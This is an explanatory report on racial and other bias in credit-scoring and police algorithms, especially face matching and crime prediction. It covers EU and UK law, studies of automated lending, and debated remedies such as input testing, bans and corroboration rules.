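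Testing by ethnic group requires data that EU law usually forbids companies to process. The Act makes a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias. The maker must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. The exception also covers other sensitive characteristics, such as religion and health. Sex and age are not in this category, so they are easier to test.

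Even if a bank is allowed to use data on ethnicity, it has nothing to analyse if it has never asked customers for it, and customers don't have to answer. American lenders estimate race instead, but a European bank that did the same would probably be creating sensitive data and would need to meet the same conditions.

The Act bans one kind of police tool regardless of bias test results. Nobody may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linking the person to a crime.

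A list like Chicago's, which ranked people whom police did not necessarily suspect of any particular offence, could fall under this ban. But because of the word "solely", a police force might argue that the ban does not apply if officers also considered other evidence. Software like PredPol's would generally fall outside the ban because it makes predictions about places. The feedback loops described earlier can therefore continue, even though they affect the people who live in those places.

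The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and EU member states agreed to postpone the duties for credit scoring and policing until 2 December 2027. Even then, a lender's existing model will generally be exempt until someone changes its design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the police, have until August 2030 to comply.

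### Britain after the Bridges judgment

South Wales Police used live facial recognition in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued because he believed the cameras had scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

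The public sector equality duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The court found that the force had failed to meet this duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, either by testing it or by getting independent verification. The court did not find that the software was biased.

South Wales Police had three answers, and the court rejected each of them:

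- The maker said it had trained the software on a wide range of faces, but it would not disclose the details because they were commercially confidential. The court accepted that a company might want to keep them secret, but held that this did not release the force from its own duty.
- An officer had analysed the people whom the system flagged. The force had deleted the data on everyone else, so nobody could calculate how often the system wrongly flagged passers-by from each group.
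- An officer checked every match before anyone acted. The court replied that people also make mistakes in identification, and that the duty concerns how a public body makes its decision, not just the outcome.

The Bridges judgment requires police to investigate possible bias, which in practice usually means obtaining a test, but it does not require them to eliminate any bias they find. When police chiefs restored the lower face-match threshold in 2024, they already had a test result, so their duty was to weigh the unequal errors seriously against the leads that a higher threshold would lose. No court has decided whether they did. Essex Police's reliance on a test of another company's software looks harder to defend.

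A separate part of the Equality Act forbids indirect discrimination, the British equivalent of disparate impact, unless the practice causing it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This applies to lenders as well as police, so a British bank must be able to justify a model that disadvantages one group, although the Act does not require the bank to look for the disadvantage.

The government's proposals of 4 November 2026 would make testing an explicit requirement for the police. The Home Office says any technology used in law enforcement must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would advise on standards and, in extreme cases, could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. The government would consult the watchdog when writing a legal code of practice.

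These plans are not law, and they do not yet specify how large a disparity a force may accept or what it must do about one. The replacement algorithm for searching stored photographs will not be available to forces until 2027, so the old software was probably still in use when inspectors found unequal errors in 2026. A duty to test would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, and the new code could prevent another reversal only if it also limits the settings that forces may use after a test finds bias.

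## Is bias testing enough, or are other measures needed?

Most people in this debate accept that bias tests can find some faults. They disagree about who should run the tests, what should happen after a bad result, and whether police or lenders should use certain systems at all.

### Treat bias as a product defect

A loan officer may not know why they turned someone down, and a court can't rerun the interview with an applicant of another race. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that software makes discrimination far easier to detect, because an investigator can examine the whole decision process. They say this depends on the law imposing suitable requirements, such as a duty to keep the training data and let others examine it.

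The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank that generally favours new technology, is more confident that makers are already fixing the problem. Its paper *The Critics Were Wrong* looked at 17 of the most accurate algorithms in NIST's 2019 face-matching tests. When set to wrongly match one in 10,000 pairs of white men, more than half of the 17 wrongly matched no more than three in 10,000 pairs of Black men, Asian men or white women. That comparison leaves out Black women, for whom false matches were most common in the British test.

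ITIF also estimated how a good algorithm would have performed in San Diego, where police and other agencies ran 25,102 searches of 1.8 million custody photographs in 2018. If half of the people searched for were not in the collection, the algorithm would have returned an innocent person about 13 times and missed about 33 people it should have found. The estimate assumes a strict threshold and photographs as good as NIST's, but stills from shop cameras are rarely that good.

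ITIF asks the government to set accuracy standards for the systems it uses, and the police to set standards for the photographs they submit. But it considers it impractical to ban face matching until the technology performs identically for every group, and complains that critics seldom say what level of accuracy would satisfy them.

### Is software fairer than the people it replaces?

A biased system may still be an improvement if the people it replaces are more biased. Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace tested this for US mortgages in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*. They used loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that cover the loss if a borrower defaults. The companies charge lenders for this guarantee based on the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the property's value. If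 two borrowers match on both, default risk cannot explain why one pays a higher interest rate.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues found in a 2019 draft that Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home, or about $158 a year on a $200,000 loan. The gap was about 40% smaller at online lenders. The smaller gap encouraged them to support technology in credit scoring, "just with accountability", in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* (2020).

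The version published in 2022 is less favourable to online lenders. For mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the racial gaps at online lenders were similar to those at other lenders. Online lenders had smaller gaps only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency. The 40% figure therefore only weakly supports the claim that algorithms price loans more fairly than people do.

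*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer benefit from automation in the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the US government guaranteed loans to small firms during the pandemic. Lenders bore no credit risk but could choose which firms to serve. Automated online lenders made about 17% of the loans but more than half of those to Black-owned firms, and the pattern was stronger in places with more racial prejudice. When traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose too. Differences in where firms applied or whether they already had a bank did not fully explain the results.

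In this study, automation meant handling applications without a loan officer. It is good evidence that removing human discretion can help. But the government carried the risk, so lenders did not need to predict who would repay and had no credit model that could have learned from flawed records. In policing, the closest comparison is the Los Angeles trial, in which an algorithm and human analysts produced a similar ethnic mix of arrests.

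### When the person harmed is not the customer

When customers return faulty kettles, the manufacturer learns of its mistakes and pays for them. But when a lender refuses a reliable borrower, that person borrows elsewhere or not at all. In the first section's example, a repaid loan earned $1,000 and a default cost $6,000. A lender that wrongly refuses 100 reliable borrowers forgoes $100,000, but its accounts show every default and not this loss. The lender and its competitors have a commercial reason to find these borrowers, but a lender will notice much sooner when it has lent to someone who defaults.

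Some unequal treatment is also profitable. *Algorithmic Accountability*, an earlier draft of a 2020 paper by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, describes lenders' incentive to charge more to borrowers who are unlikely to compare prices. These borrowers may be in a hurry, live where there are few lenders, or expect rejection because other lenders have refused them before. If a lender requires its model to maximise profit, a model that overcharges them meets that requirement, so ordinary quality checks will find no defect. Courts have held that a lender may justify a disparity by creditworthiness, but not by how much borrowers will pay.

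Police forces buy these systems, but the people harmed are suspects who had no say in the purchase. Their interests can conflict. British police chiefs, for example, reversed an increase in the face-match threshold because the higher threshold gave them fewer leads.

A company's interest in keeping its customers may not be enough to protect them from discrimination. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face matching to look for shoplifters, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It installed the software mostly in non-white neighbourhoods, used poor photographs and trained staff badly. Employees confronted or expelled shoppers because of false matches, and searched an 11-year-old girl. A regulator had to intervene, banning the company from using face matching for five years.

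Supporters of the product-defect approach can reply that liability would correct the incentive by making a firm pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it. Someone outside the firm would have to enforce that liability.

### Give outsiders the power to order a repair

*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes the law as one of the most important defences against harm from algorithms, but only to the extent that it can be enforced. Akinwumi and colleagues take a similar view and ask financial regulators to set clear expectations for testing models and finding fairer ones.

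A 2022 settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta, Facebook's parent company, shows what enforcement can add to bias testing. The department alleged that Facebook's software showed housing advertisements to some groups less than others. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act and about half a minute of its revenue that year. The penalty alone is very unlikely to have changed Meta's behaviour, but the settlement also required the company to replace the software and let an outside reviewer check the results. The parties later agreed that, by the end of 2023, 81% of housing advertisements had to reach an audience whose racial make-up was within 10% of that of the people eligible to see them. For sex, the target was 91.7% of advertisements.

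The lenders Black and colleagues studied also took testing more seriously because examiners might ask about it. But a regulator can lose interest in testing as easily as a company can. Lenders spent years building tests around a federal rule that the credit regulator abolished in 2026. An outside body can also choose a poor measure, and companies will then optimise for it and produce paperwork showing that they meet it.

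Defenders of supervision answer that this is a reason to have more than one enforcer. Massachusetts, for example, could still pursue the student lender Earnest after federal policy changed. But having several enforcers is less help to a borrower in a state whose officials have no interest in the subject, or to someone wrongly arrested in a country where no regulator examines police searches.

### Control what goes into the model

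Bartlett and colleagues would regulate the information a model uses. They base this on a 1977 Supreme Court case about a prison that hired only guards above a minimum height and weight, on the grounds that guards needed to be strong. The court accepted strength as a legitimate requirement, but the prison had not shown that its rule measured the strength the job needed. Such a rule can turn away women who are strong enough and admit men who are not.

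The input accountability test applies the same reasoning to each input. Suppose a lender wants to consider how many years an applicant has lived at their current address.

1. The lender identifies a legitimate target, which in lending is creditworthiness. Its ingredients include income, wealth and existing debt, but this example combines them into a score from 0 to 100.
2. Using past borrowers, it estimates how the input varies with the target. Suppose the result is: years at address = 1 + 0.1 × creditworthiness + residual.
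3. It calculates each borrower's residual, the part of the input that creditworthiness does not explain. Someone with a creditworthiness of 60 should have seven years at their address. If they have nine, the residual is +2, and if they have five, it is −2.
4. It checks whether the residuals are related to a protected characteristic. If they average +1 in group A and −1 in group B, the input fails and the lender must remove it.

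For example, two borrowers might both have a creditworthiness of 60, but the one from group A has lived at her address for nine years and the one from group B for five. A lender that used the same formula to estimate creditworthiness from address history alone would rate them 80 and 40, to the disadvantage of the borrower from group B. If the residuals had averaged zero in both groups, the input would have passed, even if members of group B had moved more often because they were less creditworthy. An input can pass the test when a disparity comes from the legitimate target, but not when it comes from mistakes in measuring that target.

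Bartlett and colleagues simulated the prison's problem with 800 guards and 1,200 applicants. A height cut-off rejected 93% of the women and 61% of the men, and it failed the test. An imperfect measurement of muscle passed because its mistakes did not depend on sex. With two million guards instead of 800, even the muscle measurement showed a statistically significant link with sex, although they had designed it to have none. They therefore recommend checking whether the link is large enough to matter when a measurement fails the test.

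The method was also tried on a European consumer lender. Of the 37 inputs tested, three failed the test for gender. Removing them lowered the model's AUC from 0.7434 to 0.7409, or about 25 fewer correctly ranked pairs in every 10,000. This loss of accuracy was small, but the result covers only one lender and one characteristic.

The test does not cover the cut-off, so Bartlett and colleagues would examine that separately. They cite a case about a transit police force that required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. The court rejected the argument that more fitness is always better, because an employer could use it to exclude nearly all women. It said the cut-off had to measure the minimum fitness needed for the job, and later accepted that the 12-minute limit did so. By the same reasoning, a lender that profits from lending to anyone with an 86% chance of repaying would struggle to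 justify requiring 95%.

Gillis (2022) argues in *The Input Fallacy* that regulating inputs is the wrong approach for machine learning. Gillis trained a model on Boston mortgage applications, then removed race and the ten inputs most correlated with it. The gap between white and non-white borrowers' predicted risk narrowed but did not disappear, because the remaining inputs, taken together, were still related to race. This does not prove that the remaining gap was an error. Gillis had to simulate the defaults, partly from lenders' past decisions to approve or refuse, so any prejudice in those decisions could have affected the results.

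Gillis also doubts that anyone knows what makes a borrower creditworthy. For example, research on very small loans in poor countries suggests that people may default less when they repay in public, a factor that a formula based on income and debt would leave out. If regulators allow only familiar inputs, lenders may have to ignore rent payments, even though counting them could help people with no mortgage or credit card history.

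The objection about combinations of inputs is persuasive for a model with hundreds of them, because the input accountability test examines inputs one at a time, and Bartlett and colleagues only sketch how to extend it. They also acknowledge that the test can miss bias if the target is wrong. If a lender's default records are unfair to group B in the same way as the input, the residuals may show no sign of bias.

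*Discriminating Credit Algorithms* (Gillis, 2020) proposes that, instead of setting rules for a model's inputs, regulators examine its results and ask whether gaps between groups come from differences the law accepts as legitimate. Bartlett and colleagues answer that finding a gap is easier than correcting it lawfully, since a lender may not adjust people's scores by race. The two checks could complement each other, because an input test can show a developer which variable to replace, while a results test can detect the variables' combined effect.

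### Forbid some uses altogether

In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International UK called for a ban on police systems that predict crime, whether they score places or people. Campaigners can argue for a ban even if some of these systems are accurate, on the grounds that police should not treat someone as a suspect because of what people with similar records have done.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, Boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that computer scientists often define fairness for a model alone, leaving out the people who act on its results and the institution around them. It also warns against assuming that the best solution to a social problem must be technological. For example, a team asked to equalise a reoffending score's error rates across groups may never consider whether a court needs the score.

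Jorgensen and colleagues brought together police officers, community representatives and academics, some of whom suggested that police ask what would help someone not to reoffend, such as housing or a job, instead of who will reoffend. However, the participants rejected outright only three of the 13 uses they discussed. Most groups would accept live face recognition, for instance, if police used it only for serious crimes, checked the watchlist for bias and published the results.

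Checking only for false matches can miss other racial disparities. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, a study of facial recognition commissioned by Essex Police found that a threshold which prevented false identifications of Black people also made the system miss wanted people more often if they were not Black. Black people on the watchlist were therefore more likely than others to be caught.

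A ban also harms people, though they are harder to identify. The Federation of American Scientists reports that police in New Delhi used face matching to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and that New York police made 2,878 arrests in their first five years of using it. Without face matching, detectives would rely more on eyewitnesses, who also make mistakes. Supporters of bans can reply that an arrest count does not show how many of those people were guilty, or how many cases police would have solved anyway. They can also support a narrower rule that allows searches for missing children but forbids scoring people who are not suspected of a crime.

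These arguments are strongest against tools that score people on their risk of committing future crimes, because even an accurate reoffending score is about an offence that has not happened. An accurate face match, by contrast, can identify who committed a particular offence.

### Does measuring group results encourage unequal treatment?

The US administration wants to abandon disparate impact, arguing that people who must answer for group results will start to decide by race. Its supporters can cite a case from New Haven, Connecticut, where the city gave firefighters a promotion exam, then threw out the results because they differed by race and it feared a lawsuit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had lost their chance of promotion sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. The exam was related to the job, and the city had no strong evidence of an equally valid alternative.

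Bartlett and colleagues conclude that explicitly adjusting by race would probably be illegal for an algorithm too. Unlike the administration, they would still remove an input that penalises qualified people, whether or not anyone intended the penalty.

The usual answer to the New Haven argument is that a lender can compare models before using any of them, so nobody loses a loan they had already won. But a reliable borrower who was refused, and would have been approved under any of the other models, could still object that the lender chose its model because of the model's effect on racial groups.

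Ignoring a characteristic also affects groups differently. Gillis points out that if older people default more often and a lender may not consider age, other borrowers will pay part of the cost. Ignoring a characteristic can also preserve a mistake. In one of Gillis's simulations, two groups were equally able, but colleges discriminated against minority applicants. A model that used only college attendance overestimated minority borrowers' risk. When Gillis added race to the model, the predictions for the two groups became more similar, because a missing degree no longer had to count the same for everyone.

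The objection to measuring group results is weaker when a gap comes from error, because the lender can replace a poor input or collect missing repayment data. This makes each person's estimate more accurate without holding anyone to a different standard. The objection is much stronger when the estimates are already accurate and the only way to close the gap is to approve riskier people from one group or refuse safer people from another.

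### What is known about other measures?

**Appeals** can correct mistakes in an individual's file. Americans have a legal right to dispute errors in their credit reports. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, which Gillis cites, 21% of participants had a confirmed error in at least one report. Most errors were minor, but corrections changed the credit scores of about one in 20 participants by more than 25 points. Appeals are less useful to people with thin credit files, which may contain no mistake to dispute. They also come late for suspects. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in custody after facial recognition falsely matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded man, and he needed two years to clear his name.

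**Better data** can help people whom lenders have excluded. In 2019, the federal credit regulator reported that Upstart's model, which used unconventional data, approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower. The two models differed in both data and method, so the comparison does not show how much the data contributed. More direct evidence comes from FinRegLab, a non-profit organisation, which found that measures based on money entering and leaving applicants' bank accounts generally predicted repayment as well as traditional credit scores did, and were predictive across demographic groups. But using such data intrudes on people's privacy, since lenders can extend the same approach to shopping and phone use.

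**Corroboration rules** require police to find independent evidence before they act on a face match. Human review of the match is a weaker safeguard, because the software is often better than people at recognising faces, and its mistakes tend to involve pictures that people also find difficult, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested, the city agreed to ban arrests based only on a face match, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. That rule would have blocked the main evidence against Robert Dillon, a Florida man arrested for a crime more than 300 miles from his home. The rule's effect is hard to measure, because Detroit had only three publicly known wrongful arrests of this kind before the settlement. An audit of how often officers recorded independent evidence would be more informative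 than a count of later wrongful arrests.

Bans work only if police cannot get the same result elsewhere. In 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which forbid their police to use face recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. To prevent this, a city would have to forbid its officers to request or use other agencies' searches, and check that they comply.
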